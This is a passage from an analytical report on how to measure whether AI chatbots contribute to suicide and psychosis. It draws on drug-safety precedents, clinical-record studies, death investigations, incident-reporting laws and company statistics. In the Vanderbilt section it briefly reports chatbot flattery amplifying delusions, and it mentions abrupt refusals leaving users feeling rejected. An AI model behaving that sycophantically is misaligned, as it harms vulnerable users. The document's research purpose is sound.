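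When it imposed the warning, the FDA ordered the manufacturers to run a trial, known as EAGLES. They randomly assigned 8,058 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for another 12. Half of the smokers had a stable psychiatric diagnosis. The table gives the share of each group who had a clinically significant psychiatric event.

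| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

The placebo results largely explain the original reports. Nearly one in ten smokers with a psychiatric diagnosis had such an event while taking a placebo. A conscientious doctor would have had good reason to report the same event in a patient taking varenicline.

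The trial left some doubt about the drug's safety. Among people with a diagnosis, the rate was 2.7 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce with about 1,000 people in each group. Most of the events were much less serious than a suicide attempt, and the trial was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The FDA concluded that the risk was "lower than previously suspected". The Hospitalist reports that of 19 FDA advisers, 10 voted to remove the boxed warning, 4 to modify it and 5 to keep it. The agency removed it in December 2016 and left a description of the risk in the ordinary warnings section.

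EAGLES also found that 29% of smokers with a psychiatric diagnosis stayed off cigarettes during the last four weeks of treatment on varenicline, compared with 11% on placebo. Smokers who avoided the drug because of the warning during those seven years missed a much better chance of quitting.

The old reports are still in the database. *Exploring risk signals of association between drugs and suicide*, an analysis of FDA reports from 2004 to 2024, ranks varenicline third among all drugs for suicide-related reports in people aged 18 to 44, with 2,680. An analyst who saw only that list would not know that a trial has answered most of the concern about the drug.

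### Weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (Wegovy) and liraglutide (Saxenda), mimic a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023, reports of suicidal thoughts led European and US regulators to open reviews. The reports were few for such widely used drugs. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a Reuters count of 265 such reports in the US database since 2010, while more than 20 million people a year take liraglutide or semaglutide.

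Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, used a worldwide database of 36 million reports. Suicidal ideation appeared in 94 of 30,527 semaglutide reports, or 0.31%, compared with 0.21% for all drugs. The reporting odds ratio was 1.45, high enough to count as a signal. To reduce confounding by indication, they then compared semaglutide with drugs for the same conditions, and the ratio rose. The reporting odds ratio for deaths by suicide was far below 1.

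Two other groups searched different databases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed the FDA's reports in *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist*, and *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* covers European reports.

| Database | Drug and outcome | Compared with | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Semaglutide, suicidal ideation | All other drugs | 1.45 |
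| Worldwide | Semaglutide, suicidal ideation | Metformin (diabetes) | 3.86 |
| Worldwide | Semaglutide, suicidal ideation | Orlistat (obesity) | 4.24 |
| Worldwide | Semaglutide, suicidal ideation | Dapagliflozin (diabetes) | 5.56 |
| Worldwide | Semaglutide, death by suicide | All other drugs | 0.10 |
| US | All GLP-1 drugs, any suicidal or self-injury event | Rest of the database | 0.16 |
| European | Semaglutide, any suicidal event | Dulaglutide (another GLP-1 drug) | 2.05 |
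| European | Liraglutide, any suicidal event | Dulaglutide | 3.98 |

An analyst could use this table to support almost any view of semaglutide. The ratio is lower when semaglutide is compared with all other drugs, because that group includes psychiatric medicines, whose users often have suicidal thoughts already. It is higher when the comparison is with diabetes drugs. Either comparison is reasonable, but the choice determines whether the ratio is modest or frightening. Small case counts add to the problem. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* gives a ratio of 18.1 for suicide deaths with liraglutide, based on very few cases, while Schoretsanitis's group found 0.18.

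The case details also suggested a link to the drug, with suicidal ideation reportedly resolving in 62.5% of cases after patients stopped taking it (a positive dechallenge). But suicidal thoughts often pass anyway, so without a comparison group the figure is weak evidence that the drug caused them.

The European Medicines Agency decided in April 2024 that the product information needed no change. The US review took longer. Few suicidal events had occurred in any single trial, so the FDA pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour (FDA, 2026). It also used insurance claims to compare 1.16 million people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started a different class of diabetes drug. After adjusting for initial differences between the groups, it found no higher risk of intentional self-harm in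 the GLP-1 group.

Neither result rules out harm in the most vulnerable people, since trials typically exclude patients who are already suicidal. But together they are much stronger evidence than the report ratios, and in January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the three weight-loss products that carried it. Regulators had carried that warning over from older weight-loss medicines when they approved the new ones, rather than adding it because of reports about GLP-1 drugs.

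### Antidepressants in young people

The antidepressant alarm also began with reports and publicity, and later evidence supported it. A 2026 article by Khan, Arora and Prasad in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* traces it to an October 2002 BBC documentary about paroxetine, which an estimated 4.5 million people watched. The FDA then asked manufacturers for their trial data on children. Reports of suicidality on this type of antidepressant had been rising in the United States and Britain before the official warnings, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*. A sceptic could have attributed all of this to stimulated reporting.

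FDA researchers pooled 24 antidepressant trials with about 4,600 children and adolescents. They found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common on an antidepressant as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), or about two extra cases for every hundred patients treated. None of the young people died by suicide. The agency ordered a boxed warning in October 2004.

A second analysis covered 372 trials and 99,231 adults. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) reports that adults under 25 had 2.3 times the odds of a suicide attempt on an antidepressant. The drugs made no overall difference at ages 25 to 64 and were protective from age 65. An average over all ages would have hidden both the harm and the benefit. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults.

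Stone and his co-authors are hardly neutral, since Hammad and Mosholder contributed research to the original decision and Stone later worked on psychiatric drug safety at the agency. Khan's group objects that the trials were not designed to study suicidality. This objection has some merit, although the researchers had the events reclassified by people who did not know who took which treatment. The group also objects that most of the drugs showed no significant effect individually, but this is a weak objection because single trials had too few events to be conclusive, which is why the researchers pooled them.

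### Did the warning do harm?

A warning about a useful treatment can lead to deaths if people who need the treatment stop getting it. The antidepressant warning is the most closely studied example, and researchers still disagree about it.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, used records from 11 US health plans covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. They fitted the trend from 2000 to late 2003, left out the five quarters in which the warnings arrived, and compared later results with those the earlier trend predicted. This design, called an interrupted time series, uses the projected trend to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. As a proxy for suicide attempts, they used hospital and emergency visits under a single diagnosis code, because the self-harm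 codes were too incomplete.

| Second year after the warnings | Adolescents | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant use | −31.0% | −24.3% | −14.5% |
| Visits used as a proxy for attempts | +21.7% | +33.7% | +5.2% (could be chance) |
| Deaths by suicide | No change found | No change found | No change found |

The rise in visits was about 77 extra cases among 2.5 million young people. Lu's team concluded that the warnings and coverage had reduced treatment and may have led to more suicide attempts.

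Critics objected to the proxy. Mark Olfson, quoted by PsychiatryOnline (2014), said that most visits of this kind are not suicide attempts and that most suicide attempts by young people do not lead to such a visit. He suggested that growing substance misuse could explain the rise. Moore (2014), in *Antidepressants increase, rather than decrease, risk of suicidal behaviours in younger patients*, alleged four flaws, each fatal on its own, the first being that insurance claims were unsuitable. Barber, Azrael and Miller, in a letter quoted by The BMJ, said the evidence showed no increase in attempts or deaths.

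Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, checked the proxy in three health systems with better coding. The proxy detected only about 30% to 60% of attempts, but 62% to 80% of the adolescent visits it counted were attempts. They argued that missing many attempts makes a change harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. They had also chosen in advance the date when they expected the change, and the change was abrupt.

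This is a fair answer if the proxy's accuracy stayed constant. If the share of accidental cases grew just after 2004, visits would rise even if attempts did not. The study's own figures are another reason for doubt. Antidepressant use fell more among adolescent girls (35%) than boys (26%), yet girls' visits barely changed (up 2%, well within chance), while boys' visits roughly doubled. If lost treatment were driving the increase, one would expect to see it among girls.

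The disagreement has continued. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies and kept the 11 that met their design standards. They report that mental health care fell after the warnings, and that the proxy and suicide deaths then rose markedly. The only study of whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the warnings recommended, found no evidence that they did. The Hospitalist reports that visits about depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%. Soumerai and Lu worked on both this review and the 2014 study, so the two are not independent.

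On the other side, *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 review, cites evidence that newly diagnosed young people became more likely to receive psychotherapy, and that antidepressant use returned to its old level within five years. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) argues that opponents of the warnings cited population studies misleadingly.

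Khan's group makes the boldest claim, attributing 2,365 excess deaths of children and 3,593 of young adults to the warning. The timing does not support this. Stone and colleagues point out that youth suicide fell between 2004 and 2007, while prescribing was falling, and that the steep rise among girls began around 2013, after prescribing had recovered. They put the fall among girls aged 10 to 14 at 46%, but suicide in that group was unusually high in 2004, and their table shows a fall of only about 5% when measured from 2003. With either starting year, suicide did not rise over the period when prescribing fell.

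Both sides also cite Europe as evidence. Stone's group notes that European labels advise against treating depression in under-18s with these drugs, a stricter position than the American one, and that suicide among 15- to 19-year-olds in the EU declined from 2011 to 2022. In a rejoinder, also for the Cato Institute, Khan and colleagues answer that Europe put its warning in the ordinary label text rather than in a box, and that prescribing to young people kept growing. They concede that a causal link is "methodologically difficult" to establish and propose removing the American boxed warning to see what happens, which would produce another before-and-after comparison open to the same objections as the previous one.

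The warning's best-supported harm is that fewer people received treatment, at least for a few years. Suicide attempts may also have increased, but the evidence relies heavily on a disputed proxy, and the claim that thousands died is poorly supported. The warning's effects are also hard to separate from those of the news about it. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* links periods of intense coverage in the Netherlands and Britain to temporary changes in antidepressant use, during a decade in which use doubled.

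### Which drug chatbots resemble

Among these medicines, varenicline is the closest match to chatbots in how reports arise. Smokers with a psychiatric history often had a difficult few weeks when they tried to quit, whichever treatment they took. People who talk to a chatbot about suicide are likewise at high risk regardless of its replies. This confounding is worse for chatbots because some people turn to them to cope with suicidal thoughts, and nobody starts varenicline for that reason.

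The GLP-1 drugs resemble chatbots in their rapid growth, publicity and use outside approved purposes. Consumers reported nearly half of the semaglutide cases in the worldwide database. But regulators were able to settle most of the question of suicide risk in two and a half years because they had dozens of completed trials and insurance records on millions of patients. They would start without either kind of evidence if they investigated chatbots.

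Antidepressants have the most in common with chatbots as a policy problem. People turn to both because of distress that raises their risk of suicide, and both may relieve that distress in some people and worsen it in others. The age pattern in antidepressant risk is an especially strong reason for caution because many of the publicised chatbot cases involve minors, though the press may be more likely to report those cases.

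A chatbot warning could go wrong in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant causes 50 deaths a year among a million users in distress and prevents 80. A warning that drives away 30% of users at random avoids 15 of the deaths the assistant would have caused but allows 24 that it would have prevented, so nine more people die. If the warning instead drives away 60% of those the assistant would have harmed and only 10% of those it would have saved, it avoids 30 deaths and allows eight, so 22 fewer people die. Whether the warning helps therefore depends on who stops using the assistant because of it, and suicide reports contain no information about the people it would turn away from help.

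## Clinical records, death investigations and mandatory reports

Doctors write notes on all their patients, and coroners or medical examiners look into apparent suicides, whether or not anyone blames a chatbot. Their records avoid much of the selection that shapes press coverage and lawsuits. Clinical notes also cover people whom a chatbot may have helped. But a chatbot appears in these records only if somebody asks about it or the patient brings it up, and so far few clinicians ask.

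### The Danish study

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care to a population of about 1.4 million. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, covers 53,974 patients and about 10.7 million notes staff entered between September 2022 and June 2025.

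Petrova (2026) describes the procedure in *AI and mental health*, an article for the news site PsyPost. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people misspell its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, or roughly one note in 59,000. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read these notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to symptoms, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences.

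The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Five patients used a chatbot to fixate on counting calories, which worsened an eating disorder. A few became more manic or used the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Six cases concerned suicide or self-harm. These include both patients whose suicidal thoughts seemed to get worse and patients who had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves. Someone who asks about this may have been just as suicidal beforehand, and the harm depends largely on the chatbot's reply.

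The researchers also recorded constructive use by 32 patients, who used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company when lonely, and by another 20, who used them to organise practical tasks. The 32 were counted because they used a chatbot for a sensible purpose, whether or not they got better, so comparing them with the 38 patients who seemed to get worse does not give a ratio of harm to benefit.

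### Why 38 in 53,974 is not an incidence

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which looks like a reassuringly low risk. An incidence, however, is the number of new cases among people at risk over a stated period, and neither number fits that definition. The 53,974 include patients who never used a chatbot, and the search period began two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 38 are only the cases that got through several filters:

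Recorded cases = harmed patients × share whose chatbot use came up × share of those that staff wrote down × share of those that the search found

Suppose, using invented numbers, that chatbot use came up during care for 10% of apparently harmed patients, that staff recorded it half the time, and that the search found 80% of those notes. The search would then have found 4% of these patients, so 38 recorded cases would imply about 950 in total. If half of the 950 would have deteriorated anyway, chatbots would have harmed about 475. Nobody has measured any of these percentages.

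The filters also change over time. If staff ask about chatbots more often, recorded cases can rise even when harm does not, just as publicity can increase the number of press cases. Potentially harmful cases in the Danish notes clearly increased. In Aarhus University's press release *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". The notes probably do miss most chatbot use, but any estimate of the harm they miss is a guess.

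Evidence from the United States suggests that clinicians seldom learn of patients' chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review by Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), reports that clinicians do not routinely ask about AI at intake and that patients rarely mention it. It cites a November 2025 survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 63.3% had told nobody. Users were also more likely than non-users to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so many of them probably had an opportunity to mention the chatbot without taking it. In the Danish notes, a chatbot was mentioned for only 0.23% of patients. The country, ages and dates differ, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless some chatbot use went unrecorded.

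### Other hospitals and clinics

A second records study, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, began when clinicians noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and searched the records for others. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 patients received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, and the researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. The centre may have more cases than a typical hospital, because the search began after staff had noticed a cluster.

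The percentage also has a mismatched denominator. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers discarded records in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. The 28 could therefore come only from patients with psychosis, but the 215,712 include patients treated for depression, anxiety or any other condition. For the same reason, the study would miss a depressed patient whose suicidal thoughts a chatbot had made worse.

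The study's classification of cases is more useful than its percentage. Three raters read the notes and found 73 relevant patients. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used chatbots with no apparent effect on their illness, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. A keyword count would have mixed these groups together. In 64% of the AI psychosis cases, the raters judged the chatbot to be an "amplifier" of symptoms the patient already had. They rarely judged it to have triggered new ones.

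In the AI psychosis group, 61% of patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. This may be because early psychosis makes people more vulnerable to chatbots, as the researchers believe. But first-episode patients also tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more, which could explain some of the difference. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. At a constant rate, about 16 would have, because more than half of the study period fell after that date. The excess fits the theory that GPT-4o's flattery did harm, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were also growing over the same months.

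Clinicians in Nigeria who asked every patient about AI found a much higher rate of reported harm than was found in Denmark. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes a small audit in which two clinicians at a primary care and psychiatry clinic asked 28 patients about technology and AI between April and August 2025. Three patients (11%) said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after distressing exchanges with a chatbot. The equivalent in Denmark was at most six in 53,974. With so few patients, the Nigerian share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 27%, and questions about AI stress may have led some patients to blame the chatbot. The three patients had felt rejected or invalidated, which an abrupt refusal might cause, whereas excessive agreement was behind many of the delusion cases.

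Two further projects should add detail. *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, a South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust project led by the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin, will examine how often anonymised records mention chatbots, which patients use them and how. Like the Danish study, it will depend on what clinicians wrote down. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Chat logs do not depend on what patients remember or what clinicians ask, but patients who agree to share them may differ from those who refuse.

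An easier improvement would be to ask every patient one standard question. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate*, a conference report, advises clinicians to routinely assess how much patients use chatbots, for what purpose, and whether that use is connected with suicidality. If clinicians also asked whether a chatbot had helped, and recorded "no" as carefully as "yes", the records would have a usable denominator for the first time.

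### Death investigations

Hospital notes miss many people who die by suicide because they are not psychiatric patients, but death registries include them. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Violent Death Reporting System, which records every suicide in each participating state. Trained staff summarise the death certificate and the reports of police and coroners or medical examiners. The country has about 50,000 suicides a year, and the system has more than 600 structured variables alongside the written summaries, according to *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025).

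Researchers have already used the system to study online activity. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) examined all 29,124 single suicides in the system with known circumstances among people aged 10 to 24. The researchers warn that their figures show only how common each activity was among those who died, so they cannot by themselves show how risky it is. The records are also incomplete because relatives and investigators leave things out.

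Chatbot use could be coded in the same way, even for past deaths. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities* used language models to help define and code a new variable, whether the person had dealt with legal professionals, and got results about as good as fully manual coding. But no program can recover a conversation that the police never looked for. An investigator who closed the file within weeks would have missed Sophie Rottenberg's log, which her family found months after she died. A chatbot field would therefore need at least the answers "yes", "no" and "nobody checked". If investigators left the field blank for both of the last two, searching more phones could make it look as if more deaths involved chatbots.

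Even if a field in the records captured chatbot use perfectly, researchers would need a control group of people who did not die by suicide but whose chatbot use is known in the same detail. The choice of control group can reverse the result, as these invented figures show.

| Group | Confided in a chatbot in the past month | Odds ratio for suicide |
|---|---|---|
| People who died by suicide | 30% | – |
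| Living people of the same age, sex and area | 10% | 3.9 |
| Living people who also had a similar history of suicidal thoughts | 40% | 0.6 |

Among the people who died, the odds of having confided in a chatbot were 30 to 70. Chatbots appear to almost quadruple the odds of suicide if the controls are ordinary neighbours, but appear protective if the controls are people with a similar history. The second comparison is fairer because it accounts for suicidal people seeking out chatbots. But if a chatbot made someone's suicidal thoughts worse, matching that person with an equally suicidal control would hide the harm. Researchers should therefore match people on their history before the conversations began.

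Studies that compare people who died by suicide with living controls need to measure chatbot use in the same way in both groups. If police read the phones of those who died but researchers only interview the controls, some controls will not disclose their use, and chatbots will look more dangerous than they are. Chat logs donated by the controls would reduce this problem. People who died suddenly in accidents could serve as a second control group, since the same investigators could check their phones using the same form. However, most of them would not have been at high risk of suicide.

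Neither the CDC nor any coroners' service appears to have announced a standard field for chatbot use. In England and Wales, when an investigation reveals circumstances that create a risk of future deaths, the coroner must report them to whoever may be able to act, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* explains. The recipient, which could be an AI company, has 56 days to reply in writing, and the Chief Coroner usually publishes the report and the reply. A reply could establish which version the person used and what the company has since changed, but these reports would still be case reports about harm.

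### What companies must report

Companies can see conversations that clinicians and coroners never hear about, and several laws now require them to report some of what they know. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* summarises the European and frontier-model rules. The table adds California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, as enacted in 2025.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | Benefit or exposure |
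|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | The calendar: a yearly report from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Counts referrals, but not users or conversations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and in some cases deployers, of high-risk systems | A serious incident | National authorities, with no duty to publish | Neither |
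| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office, with no duty to publish | Neither |
| California SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, a security breach or loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services; individual reports are not public | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same events as SB 53 | New York State, with no duty to publish | Neither |

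SB 243 is the only one of these laws written with suicidal users in mind. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT plausibly fit this definition, though companies may dispute that. Operators must describe how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant has 200,000 conversations a year in which the user is in crisis. If it detects half of them, the company reports 100,000 referrals. If it detects 90% the next year, the company reports 180,000, and a newspaper could describe this as an 80% rise in suicidal users. The total would also be the same whether 100,000 people each saw a crisis number once or 5,000 people each saw it 20 times, and it would not show whether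 any of them contacted the service. A company could inflate the total by showing the crisis number at every mention of sadness, which is the kind of reflexive referral that critics consider harmful.

The European rules come closer to drug safety reporting. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, or serious harm to someone's health, that an AI system directly or indirectly caused, so a suicide could qualify. Article 55 matters more here than Article 73, which will seldom apply because a general assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. The weakness is that reporting depends on the company learning of the death and accepting that its model may have played a part. Logs do not record deaths, and a company facing lawsuits has a strong reason not to concede that its model was involved. By contrast, a drug manufacturer in Europe cannot withhold a doctor's report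 merely because it disagrees that the drug was responsible.

The reports also go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine them. The *Pragmatic classification framework* adds that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. For suicide research, one omission would be a conversation that encouraged suicide in a user who then survived unhurt. Drug regulators would learn a good deal from such near misses, which are far more common than deaths.

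SB 53 and the RAISE Act will produce almost no evidence on this subject. Both laws were written to address disasters such as a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A teenager's death after months of conversation would not normally meet the threshold, and neither would a hundred separate deaths, because the harm must come from a single catastrophic event.

According to the *Framework*, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones as of May 2026. A separate New York law requires chatbot makers to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users in crisis to services such as hotlines, but it does not give researchers any data. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) describe these measures as the minimum.

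The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a suitable reporting system, but it does not cover general assistants. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, and the agency publishes most of these reports. Whether software counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, and the makers of general assistants do not market them as treatment. In November 2025, the agency's outside advisers discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, a scope that excluded the general assistants most people use. The FDA does not appear to have extended device reporting to general assistants since.

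### What a useful report would contain

A standard report should let an assessor reconstruct what happened, find duplicate reports and combine cases that involve the same product. Existing studies supply most of the fields. Chung and colleagues, for example, coded the platform, the intensity of use, the outcome, the type of evidence and the causal language each article used. The following fields are a reasonable minimum.

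| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Product | Model version, app, date, and settings such as memory or parental controls |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, days or weeks of contact, and how much of it concerned suicide |
| Timing | Dates of first use, first mention of suicidal thoughts, last conversation and outcome |
| Purpose | Crisis support, questions about symptoms, company or something unrelated |
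| Replies | The transcript if available; any crisis referral, refusal, encouragement or advice to tell someone |
| Outcome | Death, attempt, change in suicidal thoughts, contact with help, or recovery, and who confirmed it |
| Other influences | Earlier illness, treatment, recent losses and other sources of support |
| Alternative | What the person would probably have done without the assistant, and the reason for thinking so |
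| Source | Who is reporting, how they learned of the conversation, any lawsuit, and a coded identifier |

Without the model version, an investigator cannot resend the messages to the same system or tell whether an update has already fixed the problem. The length of the exchange matters because, as Morrin and colleagues point out, some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. A form that recorded only the worst reply would miss this gradual change.

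The purpose field resembles a proposal by McBain and colleagues, published in August 2026 and summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service. They propose dividing conversations into crises, clinical help-seeking, and broader emotional or personal use, because each needs a different check. For example, the assistant has to detect danger reliably in a crisis, while broader emotional use raises questions about dependence.

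The same form should accept reports of good outcomes. A user who says that an assistant helped them through a crisis should have to supply the assistant's version, the dates and the transcript, just as a bereaved parent would, and an assessor should ask just as sceptically what would have happened without the assistant. These reports would not correct the imbalance between recorded harms and benefits, but they would give investigators helpful replies to study alongside the dangerous ones.

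Reports on individuals cannot supply the denominator for a rate of harm. The *Framework* recommends phrasing every monitoring question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subjects, their opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example, among adults who told a particular version of an assistant that they were thinking about suicide, how many attempted it within 30 days? Case reports identify some of the attempts. For the rest of the data, each company would have to publish how many people disclosed suicidal thoughts to each version in each period, and how long their conversations lasted. The AI Act and its code of practice already require some providers to collect data on their systems after release, but neither specifies how to analyse the data or requires this number.

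## Company data on suicidal conversations and expected deaths

The companies that run chat assistants could supply the denominator that case reports and clinical records lack, because every disclosure to an assistant passes through their servers. Only OpenAI appears to have published a figure. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate led to headlines such as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

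### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This measure is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs, and thoughts without a plan. If, for example, users sent 20 billion messages a week, 0.05% would be 10 million, or about eight for each of the 1.2 million people. But some of those messages would come from people who never gave an explicit sign and so are not among the 1.2 million.

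At 1.2 million people a week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI has not said which is closer to the truth, and a small group in a long crisis needs different help from a very large group having one bad week.

OpenAI reports that replies falling short of its own standard for suicide and self-harm became about 65% less common in live traffic, compared with the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August 2025. It did not publish the rate before or after, and a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one reply that mattered, 84,000 people a week would still get a poor one at 7%, compared with 4,200 at 0.35%.

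Clinicians don't always agree on whether a reply is poor. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations, and they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If a fifth of the replies were undesirable, two raters who each picked a fifth at random would agree on 68% of them, so the midpoint of OpenAI's range, 74%, would be only slightly better than chance. If half were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and 74% would be well above it. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is suicidal.

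### Later figures and other companies

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15% figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Safe replies rose by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that ran across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. Both figures are relative gains on difficult cases. A 50% rise could take safe replies from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

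A feature that OpenAI launched the same month could produce better data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can name a contact whom the company may alert if the user seems to be in danger. Software flags the conversation, and trained staff review it, ideally within an hour, before the company alerts anyone. The share of flags that reviewers confirm would directly measure how often the software is right, at least for people who sign up. OpenAI gave no counts when it announced the feature.

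OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, covered the time they spent on ChatGPT. They averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story that draws on Reuters. The average can be low even if a small number of teenagers are in serious trouble. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, lists what parents still don't know, including how many accounts are linked to a parent's, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers received no alerts after discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to become active after accounts are linked.

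Anthropic runs a detector on Claude.ai that displays a banner with crisis services in response to possible suicidal thoughts or fictional scenarios about suicide. Showing the banner to a novelist does little harm, but a count of banners would overstate the number of people at risk. Anthropic's post does not include that count. For a separate study of how people use Claude, Anthropic drew a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from April 2025 and accepted automatic labels once they agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. Labels of that quality may be good enough for common topics, but not for something that occurs in perhaps one conversation in a thousand.

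Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, does not appear to have published one either. OpenAI's percentage may be a poor estimate for Character.AI, whose users are younger and come for companionship. The US Federal Trade Commission might obtain more data. In September 2025, it opened an investigation into how chatbot makers measure negative effects on children and teenagers, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*.

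Outside researchers mostly have to use public conversations. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) cites a paper by McBain and colleagues on how common mental health discussions are in such conversations. People probably disclose less when they know that strangers may read their messages, so these collections are likely to undercount suicidal thoughts.

### Why rare conversations are hard to count

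A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. When real cases are very rare, even a tiny error rate among the harmless ones produces many false alarms.

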